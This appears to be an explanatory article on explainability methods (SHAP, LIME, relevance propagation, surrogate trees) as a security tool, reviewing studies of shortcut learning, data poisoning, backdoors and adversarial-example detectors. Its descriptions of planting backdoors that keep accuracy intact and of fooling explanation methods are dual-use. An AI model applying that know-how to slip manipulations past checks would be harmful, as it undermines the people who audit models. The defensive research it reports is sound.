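# Explainability and transparency of AI models as a security measure in safety-critical applications

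## What does it mean to explain an AI model, and why might that make it more secure?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that develops ways of showing people why an AI model produces its outputs. MYCIN, a program of the early 1970s that diagnosed blood infections, could already list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Machine learning made the task much harder because a machine-learning model derives its own rules from example data. In a neural network, these rules are millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which nobody can read as they would read a program. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a 2023 paper by Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, reviews how people use XAI methods in computer security. It reports 42 articles on explainability, learning and cybersecurity in 2015 and more than 2,600 in 2021.

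Engineers usually judge a model by its accuracy on data held back from training. Most such measures need only the model's predictions and the true labels, as Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Anyone who also asks for an explanation must therefore want to know something the score leaves out, such as how the model reached its answers. A model may have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with the task. One image classifier, for instance, recognised horses by a copyright tag that happened to accompany horse photographs. Such a shortcut is harmless in a photo library but much less so in a safety-critical application, where a wrong output can cause death, injury, or serious damage to property or essential services.

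### Transparency, explanation and interpretable models

Transparency means access to information about a model, such as its data, design, limits, logs and internal workings. An explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output, or of how it behaves in general. Either can exist without the other. A developer can publish every weight of a neural network without helping readers understand any of its decisions, and a company can attach an explanation to every output while keeping the model itself secret. Usage varies considerably. Lipton uses "transparency" for models whose mechanism a person can follow, and legislators attach their own duties to the word.

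There are two ways to explain an AI model. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read its calculation as the explanation. Small decision trees and short linear formulas are the usual examples.

Lipton proposed several tests for whether a model is simple enough to understand. The strictest requires that a person, given the input and the model's parameters, can work through every step of the calculation in reasonable time. A looser test requires only that each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. No family of models automatically passes the strict test, since a very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) follows the same scheme and therefore caps the depth of standard decision trees in its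 experiments, so that a person can still inspect the whole model at once.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a model's output can be convincing and still be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that researchers often conflate: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what drove the output. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

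An explanation can help people decide well without being faithful to the model's reasoning, so the quality of their decisions does not measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlighted words had no bearing on the model's reasoning. People cannot measure faithfulness by rating explanations either, because anyone able to recognise a faithful one would already understand the model. A more direct test, called erasure, is to delete the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and check that the output changes, then delete the lowest-ranked parts and check that it does not.

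Erasure also has a weakness because it treats the parts of an input as if they acted independently. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds usefulness as a quality separate from faithfulness and plausibility, and considers all three still hard to evaluate reliably. The gap between faithful and plausible explanations is especially easy to overlook in language models because they can explain themselves in fluent prose. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes their convincing but unreliable self-explanations partly to training that rewards the answers people prefer.

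The claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs to be checked. Researchers once treated attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs words against one another, as a built-in explanation. Later work cited by Jacovi and Goldberg cast doubt on that.

### Four kinds of explanation

An attribution is a post-hoc explanation that gives each part of the input a score for its share in the output. For an image, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture. Some methods mask or delete parts of the input and measure how much the output changes. Others use the model's internals to calculate how sensitive the output is to a slight change in each part.

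A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the complicated one. LIME, a widely used method, builds a surrogate for inputs close to a given one. It generates many variations of that input, records the original model's outputs and fits a simple formula to them. One can check how often the surrogate and the original agree, but agreement does not prove that both based the answer on the same features of the input.

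A counterfactual is an altered input that would have produced a different output, ideally with as small a change as possible. For example, it could be the same image without a sticker, which the model would have classified as a stop sign. Counterfactuals are easy to understand and test, but one output may have many, and somebody has to choose which to show.

The fourth approach examines internal activations, the numbers that a neural network computes on the way from input to output. A researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from these numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network. To find out whether the model uses it, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which a hospital or carmaker may not have if it buys the model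 as a sealed product. Surrogates, counterfactuals and some attributions need only inputs and outputs.

### Shapley values, with a worked case

One family of attributions has an exact mathematical definition. In 1951 the economist Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing the proceeds of joint work among people who contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models under the name SHAP, with the features of the input as the players and the model's score as the proceeds. For a set $N$ of $n$ features, the share of feature $i$ is

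$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is any group of features that does not include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the features in $S$ are present. The square bracket is the change in the score when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction weights this change by the probability that, if all the features are added in random order, exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The share is therefore the feature's average contribution over every possible order.

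A hypothetical road-sign classifier gives "speed limit" a score of 0.05 when neither the sign's shape nor a sticker is present. The score stays at 0.05 with the shape alone, but is 0.65 with the sticker alone and 0.95 with both. The two features can be added in only two orders, shape first or sticker first.

| Order of arrival | Added by the shape | Added by the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, then sticker | 0.00 | 0.90 |
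| Sticker, then shape | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The shares of 0.15 and 0.75 add up to 0.90, the full rise from 0.05 to 0.95. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline, which in SHAP is the average prediction. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) names this as an advantage over LIME, which does not guarantee it. The breakdown is useful to someone guarding the classifier because it shows that five sixths of the rise comes from a sticker, which should not affect how the model classifies a road sign.

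The case also shows how much interpretation goes into a single number. The shape adds nothing on its own but receives 0.15, because shape and sticker together add 0.30 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula splits this joint effect equally between them.

Another difficulty is that exact calculation takes too much computation for most real models. Two features require four scores, but twenty require more than a million, and an image has far more parts than that. SHAP therefore relies on approximations. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains that the general-purpose versions assume that features are independent and that the model behaves linearly. The shares may then add up correctly and still misdescribe a model in which features work together, as in the sign example.

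### Accidents and opponents

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as the avoidance of unintended harmful outcomes and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks. It illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number that the sender computes from the message, reveals accidental corruption. It does not protect against an attacker, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. Protecting against an attacker requires an authentication code, which depends on a secret key.

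Lipton's account of a model for pneumonia patients shows how an accident can happen. The model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withheld the treatment that kept patients with asthma alive. Nobody intended this, and a test on similar records would have shown the same pattern.

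An opponent looks for such weaknesses or creates them. Lin and colleagues note that a driverless car may be safe in ordinary traffic and still be open to remote hacking. If the hacking causes a crash, the security failure has become a safety failure. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) points out that measures that reduce accidents can leave clear gaps against deliberate attack. Lin and colleagues list explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, as safety tools, and warn that more transparency might reveal vulnerabilities to attackers. Whether explanation methods are also security tools is disputed.

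### Where an opponent can act

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks partly by what the attacker controls. Three points of control matter most for a model's decisions: the training data, the model itself and the inputs it receives in use. Accuracy tests miss different things at each of these points.

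Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what the model learns. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything, and ordinary performance figures usually expose it. Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few inputs of the attacker's choosing. If it affects five images, accuracy on a test set of 10,000 changes by at most 0.05 percentage points even if all five are in the set, and most likely none are. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a signal the attacker has chosen, called the trigger. Tests without the trigger do not reveal the backdoor. Detectors that protect industrial control systems, for example, are vulnerable to poisoning because their operators often retrain them on data from the running plant.

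An attacker may instead alter the finished model, for example as a supplier or as someone with access to a supplier's systems. Noppel and Wressnegger, in a *SoK* of their own on attacks against explanations, write the attacker's usual constraint as

$$\text{acc}(\text{original})-\text{acc}(\text{manipulated})\le\varepsilon$$

where acc is accuracy on test data and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. In words, the manipulated model must score about as well as the original, because otherwise it would fail the buyer's checks. A stricter version requires the two models to agree on almost every input, mistakes included. Good accuracy is therefore part of the attacker's specification and cannot count as evidence of innocence. Nor can the buyer simply read the model for flaws, since, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, people may not be able to audit weights in the way they can often audit open-source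 software.

The remaining point of attack is the input. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make the model get it wrong. Researchers have used such inputs to make image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. Accuracy tests don't reveal this weakness because the test images come from the same source as the training images, and the model performs well on those. Such attacks also occur outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector was uncertain about, and that the attackers had used fairly simple methods.

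### The security argument and its assumptions

All of these attacks can change the reasons for at least some of a model's decisions while leaving its accuracy score intact. The case for explanation as a security measure starts from this observation.

A manipulated decision has an abnormal cause, such as a sticker, a faint pattern of pixels or an association that someone planted in training.

Step 2: An explanation displays the causes of a decision.

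Step 3: The abnormality therefore becomes visible, even where the output looks ordinary and the accuracy score is high.

Step 4: A person or an automatic check can then reject the input, or withdraw or repair the model.

Noppel and Wressnegger report that progress in post-hoc explanation raised the hope that these methods would uncover adversarial examples and backdoors. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) partly illustrates the third step with a model that explains its own decisions. In two cases where the model misjudged network traffic, the explanation pointed to features with unusual values, which is what an analyst would want to see. But two cases are very few, and both were presented as ordinary errors, where nobody was trying to hide the cause.

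The argument assumes that the explanation is faithful. If it is merely plausible, an analyst may look at a heatmap centred on the sign when the sticker is determining the model's output. Security requires more faithfulness than most other uses. Jacovi and Goldberg consider perfect faithfulness practically unattainable, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information, and they recommend judging methods by their degree of faithfulness. That is sensible advice for a developer who wants to understand typical behaviour, but an attacker will prefer inputs where the explanation and the model diverge. Noppel and Wressnegger warn of this divergence and find that current post-hoc methods can themselves be manipulated.

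It also assumes that the abnormality stands out, which a faithful explanation does not guarantee. Vassilev and colleagues give one possible reason why adversarial examples exist: image models rely on features that do not match human perception. If a model also uses such features for its correct decisions, a faithful explanation of an attack may look no stranger than an explanation of a correct decision. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. The problem is worse with an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack with it in mind.

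Researchers often evaluate a detector by its AUROC, which measures how reliably it ranks attacks above harmless inputs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, may matter more to an operator. If a car's camera reads 1,000 signs a day, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would raise about ten false alarms daily, even though the car might never encounter a real attack.

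Finally, someone or something has to act on what the explanation shows. A car approaching a junction cannot wait for an analyst to study a heatmap, so it needs an automatic rule, and somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as abnormal and how the car should respond. When people have time to study an explanation, it has to suit their work. Nadeem and colleagues found that 58 per cent of the security studies they classified aimed to assist the people who use a model, such as malware analysts, but researchers had evaluated their explanations with users in only 14 per cent of cases.

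## Can explanations reveal weaknesses before a system is put to use?

Engineers have far more time to study a model's explanations before release than once it is steering a car. Most research on this stage deals with models' reliance on shortcuts, which some researchers call the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans had learned to read his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see their faces.

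A shortcut is a quality fault because the model fails wherever the incidental feature is missing. It is also a security gap, because whoever controls the feature controls the output. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure this control with a "spurious score". For a model $f$, a feature $c$ and the class $j$ that the feature favours, it is

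$$\text{score}(c,j)=P\bigl[f(x+c)=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\bigr]$$

where $x$ is an input without the feature and $x+c$ is the same input with the feature added. In words, it is the share of inputs that switch to class $j$ when someone adds the feature. The researchers needed the score to confirm that their test models really relied on a shortcut, but it is equally the success rate of an attacker who can add the feature. They classed a model as defective above 0.85, which means that more than 17 in 20 such attempts would succeed.

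How much an attacker gains depends on which feature the model uses. Adebayo and colleagues cite a model that detected hip fractures by the type of scanner, which a patient can hardly choose. But the sender of network traffic sets many of the values that an intrusion detector examines. If the detector recognises an attack only by some habit of the people who recorded the training data, an attacker without that habit may go unnoticed without trying to hide.

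Explanations could help a model's designers find such gaps, but Nadeem and colleagues found support for designers in only 22.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed.

### From single explanations to whole datasets

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, contains the best-known early demonstration. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

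The researchers then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The model got eight right but misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 named snow as something it might be using. After the students saw explanations of the same ten predictions, only three trusted the model and 25 named snow.

This was an easy test because snow is plainly visible, both errors pointed to it, and almost half the students had suspected it before seeing any explanation. There was also no comparison group that looked at the images again without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from looking twice.

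Another experiment in the same paper shows more clearly what explanations can add to an accuracy score. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, then trained a second after removing many incidental clues, such as words from the message headers. The first was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0 per cent against 88.6) but less accurate on websites about the same two subjects (57.3 per cent against 69.0), so anyone choosing by the held-out score would have picked the wrong model. Lay people who compared explanations for a handful of posts usually picked the second, especially when software had selected posts whose explanations together covered many important features.

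Inspecting a handful of examples leaves most of the data unexamined. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, automated more of the search. Their software computes a heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones together. It also checks whether the groups are clearly separate, which suggests that the model has several distinct ways of recognising the class. A person then inspects the groups. If the heatmaps in one group centre on something unrelated to the task, the last step is to change that feature and see whether the output changes.

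The heatmaps come from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the model's output score and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ in the layer below to neuron $j$. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons in the layer below in proportion to their contributions. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

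Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to a public collection of 9,963 photographs and two classifiers, a neural network and an older type of model. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, with an average precision of 81.60 per cent for the network and 80.45 per cent for the older model. But the older model's heatmaps fell into four groups: one centred on horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on a source tag in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag, which nobody had noticed when the collection became a standard test. The older model no longer recognised the horse in a photograph after the researchers removed the tag, and it classified a sports car as a horse after they pasted the tag onto the car's picture.

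The neural network did not use the tag but relied on a different shortcut. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the strips of plain blue that the software had added at the edges to make the pictures square. The researchers had missed this when they checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, and noticed it only through the grouping. Changing how the software filled the edges strongly affected the output.

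*Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning* (Warnecke, 2024) uses a related method that selects typical and outlying explanations for inspection. Warnecke applied it to models for security tasks, such as finding malware and software vulnerabilities, and found that many did not necessarily solve the problem their developers had trained them for.

Explanations can themselves be unreliable. In *Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) compared nine explanation methods on system logs, malware and manipulated images, and found that they disagreed widely about which features mattered. When a group of heatmaps looks suspicious, the suspect feature therefore needs to be tested by experiment before it is treated as a finding.

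### Medical images and shared models

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported AI models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) suspected that the models had learned something other than signs of the disease. Very few COVID-19 images existed, so developers had to combine different collections. If nearly all the infected patients come from one collection and the others from another, a model can score well just by recognising the collection. Janizek called this "worst-case confounding" in an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

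Physics World reported in *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use* that three researchers built a model representative of those in dozens of studies. They varied it slightly to produce hundreds more, which they audited on thousands of X-rays. The models performed worse on new datasets, and explanation methods then showed that they relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease.

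Developers usually guard against such faults by testing a model on data from elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that this is not enough, because the same shortcuts may also work in new hospitals. A model could therefore pass the external test and still be manipulated by anyone able to alter the feature it relies on, which is a strong argument for explanations.

The faulty models probably did little practical harm. *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts that could lead to misdiagnosis*, in Imaging Technology News, reported evidence that several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought such models were rarely, if ever, used clinically.

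A shortcut can spread further if it is in a shared component. Many developers start from a general model trained by another organisation on unlabelled data, and add a small classifier for their own task. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a COVID-19 classifier this way on PubMedCLIP, a general model for medical images. They combined 2,597 X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 X-rays from a more varied public collection. Overall accuracy, weighted equally between the two classes, was 88.6 per cent. The classifier made no errors on the NIH images, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40 per cent of the uninfected cases from the public collection.

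A developer who knew where each image came from could have found this by calculating the scores separately for each source. Kauffmann and colleagues found the cause without that information, by explaining which features made PubMedCLIP treat two images as similar. For pairs of infected patients, the features were text annotations that appeared on both X-rays. The fault was therefore already in the general model, and other medical classifiers built on that model could inherit it.

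The researchers found a less visible shortcut in a system for factory inspection, which flags a product if its photograph differs too much from those of faultless products. Ordinary heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, but they also marked some of the background as relevant for no clear reason. The researchers then divided the explanation by spatial frequency, which separates coarse shapes from fine detail, and traced the background relevance to very fine detail unrelated to the defects. To test this, they resized the photographs with better software, which smooths such detail away. The share of defects the system missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent, although the image quality had improved. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported that every such detector in its tests was sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

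### Decision trees extracted from intrusion detectors

Heatmaps suit images, but a heatmap of network traffic would mean little to most people. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) used surrogates instead in *AI/ML for Network Security*. Their software, Trustee, takes a finished model and its training data and produces a small decision tree that approximates the whole model. LIME approximates a model only around a single input.

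Trustee draws a sample of the data, typically 30 per cent, and labels it with the model's outputs. It trains a tree on part of this sample and tests it on the rest. Wherever the tree and the model disagree, it adds the case to the data with the model's output, so that later trees can learn from it. After about 50 rounds, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, or agreement with the model, and prunes it to the few branches that cover the most inputs.

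One such tree could still be a fluke of sampling. In 50 runs on one model, a tree's average agreement with the others occasionally fell to about 80 per cent. Trustee therefore repeats the procedure, typically ten times, and returns the tree that agrees most with the others.

The researchers applied Trustee to seven published models that they could fully reproduce. One was a neural network that distinguished virtual private network (VPN) traffic from other traffic using the first 784 bytes of each session. Its developers had reported almost perfect results. The tree that Trustee extracted used only three of those bytes, yet it reproduced every decision in the test data.

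Inspecting the data showed why three bytes were enough. Recordings of ordinary traffic always began with a type of header that about 90 per cent of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same position in the file held different information in the two classes. One of the three bytes was a protocol number in most VPN samples and part of a network card's address in the others. The model had learned to recognise a difference in file format unrelated to VPNs.

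Jacobs and colleagues then altered bytes in the test data and ran the original network again. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's examples that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. A perfect model scores 1.

| Bytes altered | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| The three bytes in the tree | 0.955 |
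| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The second row shows that a surrogate can match a network's outputs perfectly without identifying everything the network relies on. The network did not need the three bytes the surrogate tree used, because the same difference in format had left many other clues. Removing only those three bytes would not have fixed the problem. The tree was still useful because it led the researchers to the faulty part of the data. They confirmed the fault by altering the first 128 bytes, after which the network did little better than chance.

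Another case concerned Heartbleed, an attack that makes a vulnerable server send back contents of its memory. The researchers trained a detector on CIC-IDS-2017, a widely used artificial dataset with 13 kinds of attack, and the detector identified every Heartbleed sample in the test data. The full decision tree had 899 nodes, too many for anyone to read, but the top rule of the pruned version picked out all the Heartbleed samples by the size of the server's largest response. When the researchers removed that feature, a measure of timing separated the attacks almost as well, because the connections in the recording stayed open between messages.

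They generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with different timing, and the detector missed all of them. The responses were about as large as before, so the top rule of the pruned tree should still have caught the attacks. Here too, the model depended on more than the tree showed.

The same dataset misled nPrintML, a system that works directly on the bits of network packets and achieved an F1 score of 0.999. The tree relied on bits of the "time to live" field, a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. In the dataset, harmless traffic came from inside the network and attacks came from outside, so the counter revealed where a packet came from. The researchers removed this field and other prominent ones step by step, retraining the model each time. With only one optional field left, the model still scored 0.990.

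On real traffic from a university campus, the nPrintML model recognised none of 1,344 attempts to overload a server and about 14 per cent of 1,366 port scans, in which an attacker looks for open entry points. The labels came from another intrusion detector and may contain errors, but errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop in detection.

The fourth case was Kitsune, which learns normal traffic and scores deviations from it. A tree with three branches reproduced most of the variation in its scores for Mirai, malware that takes over connected devices. The tree showed that these scores depended mainly on the packet rate. When the researchers reduced the volume of attack traffic, the scores fell into the normal range.

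These findings are unusually well documented because each explanation led to a prediction that the researchers then tested on the original model. They do not show how common such faults are, since Jacobs and colleagues could examine only models with public code and data, and they describe their cases as unrepresentative. They also point out that one confirmed shortcut proves a model untrustworthy, but that finding none does not prove it can be trusted. Interpreting the tree also requires someone who knows what byte 49 of a recording normally contains.

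### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In all these studies, the researchers either had planted the shortcut or were already looking for problems. Adebayo and colleagues tested a harder case, in which an engineer receives a model that relies on a hospital's tag to detect arthritis in knee X-rays, and the engineer has no reason to suspect the tag.

The researchers trained defective models with a spurious score above 0.85 and normal ones with a score below 0.1. The tasks were to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and recognise dog breeds. The shortcut was a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They tested three kinds of explanation: attributions, rankings of the training examples that most influenced an output, and TCAV, which measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user specifies in advance.

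For attributions, they measured the visual similarity of heatmaps on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. The results below cover bone age and the tag, using two of the four attribution methods.

| Heatmaps compared | Simple gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Tag present: defective model and an ideal heatmap showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
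| Tag absent: defective model and normal model | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Tag present: normal model and the same ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that attributions can confirm a visible shortcut if the engineer already suspects it. The third row is more troubling because the heatmaps also highlighted the tag in models that ignored it, so an engineer could easily reject a sound model. All the attribution methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. TCAV raised fewer false alarms, but it also missed the blur and could not reveal a concept that nobody had specified.

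The second row represents an engineer who has only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations would not alert that person. Their figures are less clear-cut. By their own rule of thumb, 0.37 is only weak similarity, so the defective model's heatmaps did look different from a normal model's. But an engineer who has received only one model cannot make that comparison.

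Their experiment with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, supports the conclusion more directly. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The defective model's median rating was 4 without explanations. Among participants who had not been warned about shortcuts, it fell to 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation, which suggests some doubt but not rejection. Among those who had been warned, only participants using TCAV rejected the model, with a median rating of 2.

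This seems to conflict with the work of Lapuschkin and colleagues, whose grouping method uncovered an aeroplane shortcut that nobody had suspected. The difference is largely in the data. Their pictures contained the shortcut, and comparing thousands of heatmaps revealed a pattern that was invisible in any single one. Adebayo and colleagues left the shortcut out of the data in their hardest comparison. A developer whose test data lack the relevant feature is in the same position, and someone who plants a backdoor can arrange for the test data to lack it.

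Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than people can see. They replaced the human judge with a classifier that decides whether an explanation came from a defective model. For each of three artificial shortcuts, they trained 100 defective and 100 normal models on simple images of geometric shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each, so that it could not succeed by memorising individual models.

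The classifier's accuracy was 0.72 to 0.83 with heatmaps, depending on the shortcut, and 0.80 to 0.89 with influential training examples. Guessing would give 0.5. When the shortcut was a small square in the corner of the image, influential examples still gave 0.86 on pictures that neither contained the square nor belonged to the class it marked, while heatmaps gave only 0.59.

Cardozo and colleagues therefore recommend developing tools that extract this hidden information. Their own classifier is not yet such a tool, because they trained it on models with the same shortcut it later had to detect. An engineer looking for an unknown shortcut has no such models to train a classifier on.

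## Can explanations detect manipulated inputs while a system is running?

Inspecting a model before release cannot stop adversarial examples made afterwards, so the operator has to check inputs as they arrive, usually without a person looking at them. An altered input may look normal, and so may the model's confidence. *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Saito and Wang, 2019) shows a photograph that a network classified as an African elephant with 99.00 per cent confidence and, after a change too small to notice, as a ping-pong ball with 99.21 per cent confidence. However, the attribution scores for the altered picture were visibly smaller.

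For each input, an attribution-based detector computes the model's output and an attribution, then raises an alarm if the attribution is unlike those of harmless inputs. The attribution has to meet fewer requirements than one that a person inspects. It does not have to be understandable or even faithful, as long as it differs reliably between harmless and altered inputs.

Saito and Wang trained simple classifiers on the SHAP values of 10,000 pairs of original and altered photographs. The classifiers told the two apart with about 99 per cent accuracy or more. All the alterations came from variants of one attack, and none was designed to evade the detector.

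### Two detectors from 2019

Two other detectors of that year had more extensive tests, though on small images and networks. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, used leave-one-out attribution, which erases one pixel at a time and records how far the model's score falls:

$$\phi_i(x)=f_c(x)-f_c(x_{(i)})$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to its chosen class $c$, and $x_{(i)}$ is the image with pixel $i$ set to zero. The researchers noticed that these scores were more widely spread in altered images. They suspect that an attack moves the image into a region where the model's output is unstable. To measure the spread, they used the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores:

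$$\text{IQR}=Q_{0.75}(\phi)-Q_{0.25}(\phi)$$

This measure works poorly when the model's confidence in the wrong answer varies from attack to attack. Yang and colleagues therefore also calculated attributions for neurons in the middle layers, where signs of uncertainty remained. In this "multi-layer" version, which gives ML-LOO its name, a simple statistical model (logistic regression) combines the spreads from the different layers into one score.

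Tests of ML-LOO used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. For each of six attacks, the detector was trained on 1,000 altered images and their originals, then tested on another 1,000 pairs. At a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, it caught more than 95 per cent of the altered images from most attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the share it caught ranged from nearly all on MNIST to 7 per cent for one attack on CIFAR-100.

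The detector also caught far fewer images when it had not been trained on the attack that produced them. On CIFAR-10, it caught 96 per cent of the images from an attack called PGD at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, but 21 per cent when the researchers trained it only on a different attack, Carlini–Wagner. The same change reduced its detection rate for FGSM, a simpler relative of PGD, from 82 to 4 per cent. ML-LOO also performed poorly on attacks of varying confidence. It caught 25 per cent of the Carlini–Wagner images in that test, although it had trained on the same mixture. Yang and colleagues report no test against an adaptive attacker.

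Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, trained a second neural network to recognise attacks. They calculated Shapley values for the neurons in the classifier's penultimate layer, whose activations represent fairly abstract features, rather than for pixels. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had 64 such neurons and ten classes, so each image produced 640 values, which they call its signature.

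Fidel and colleagues expected an attack to change fragile features, which predict the class well but shift easily, and to leave sturdier ones intact. The signature of one altered picture of a car, which the classifier labelled a cat, fitted this idea. It kept two of the five distinctive rows found in the signatures of normal cars and contained part of a pattern typical of cats. The researchers call their interpretation of this picture speculative.

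Fidel and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. To imitate an unknown attack, they left one type of attack out of training at a time and tested the detector on that type. The AUROC was then 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on MNIST, so the detector seemed to generalise much better than ML-LOO. This is likely because it had trained on a wide range of other attacks, whereas ML-LOO had trained on only one. They left tests against an adaptive attacker to future work.

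### How much the explanation adds

A high detection rate alone does not show that explanations are useful, because a detector without them might do equally well. Yang and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing ML-LOO against three detectors that examine the network's internal activations without computing attributions. The table gives the percentage of altered CIFAR-10 images caught at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate for two classifiers, ResNet and DenseNet. "Best other" is the best result among the three other detectors for that attack.

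| Attack | ResNet: best other | ResNet: ML-LOO | DenseNet: best other | DenseNet: ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 29 | 82 | 17 | 99 |
| PGD | 54 | 96 | 69 | 99 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 57 | 86 | 48 | 33 |
| DeepFool | 60 | 89 | 51 | 24 |
| Boundary | 64 | 92 | 62 | 31 |
| JSMA | 49 | 46 | 41 | 12 |

Attributions clearly helped against five of the six attacks on ResNet, but they helped against only two on DenseNet. A detector that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those typical of each class had the best result against the other four. Comparing ML-LOO with the best of three rivals for each attack is somewhat unfair, since an operator would have to settle on one, but all four of its losses on DenseNet were to this same detector.

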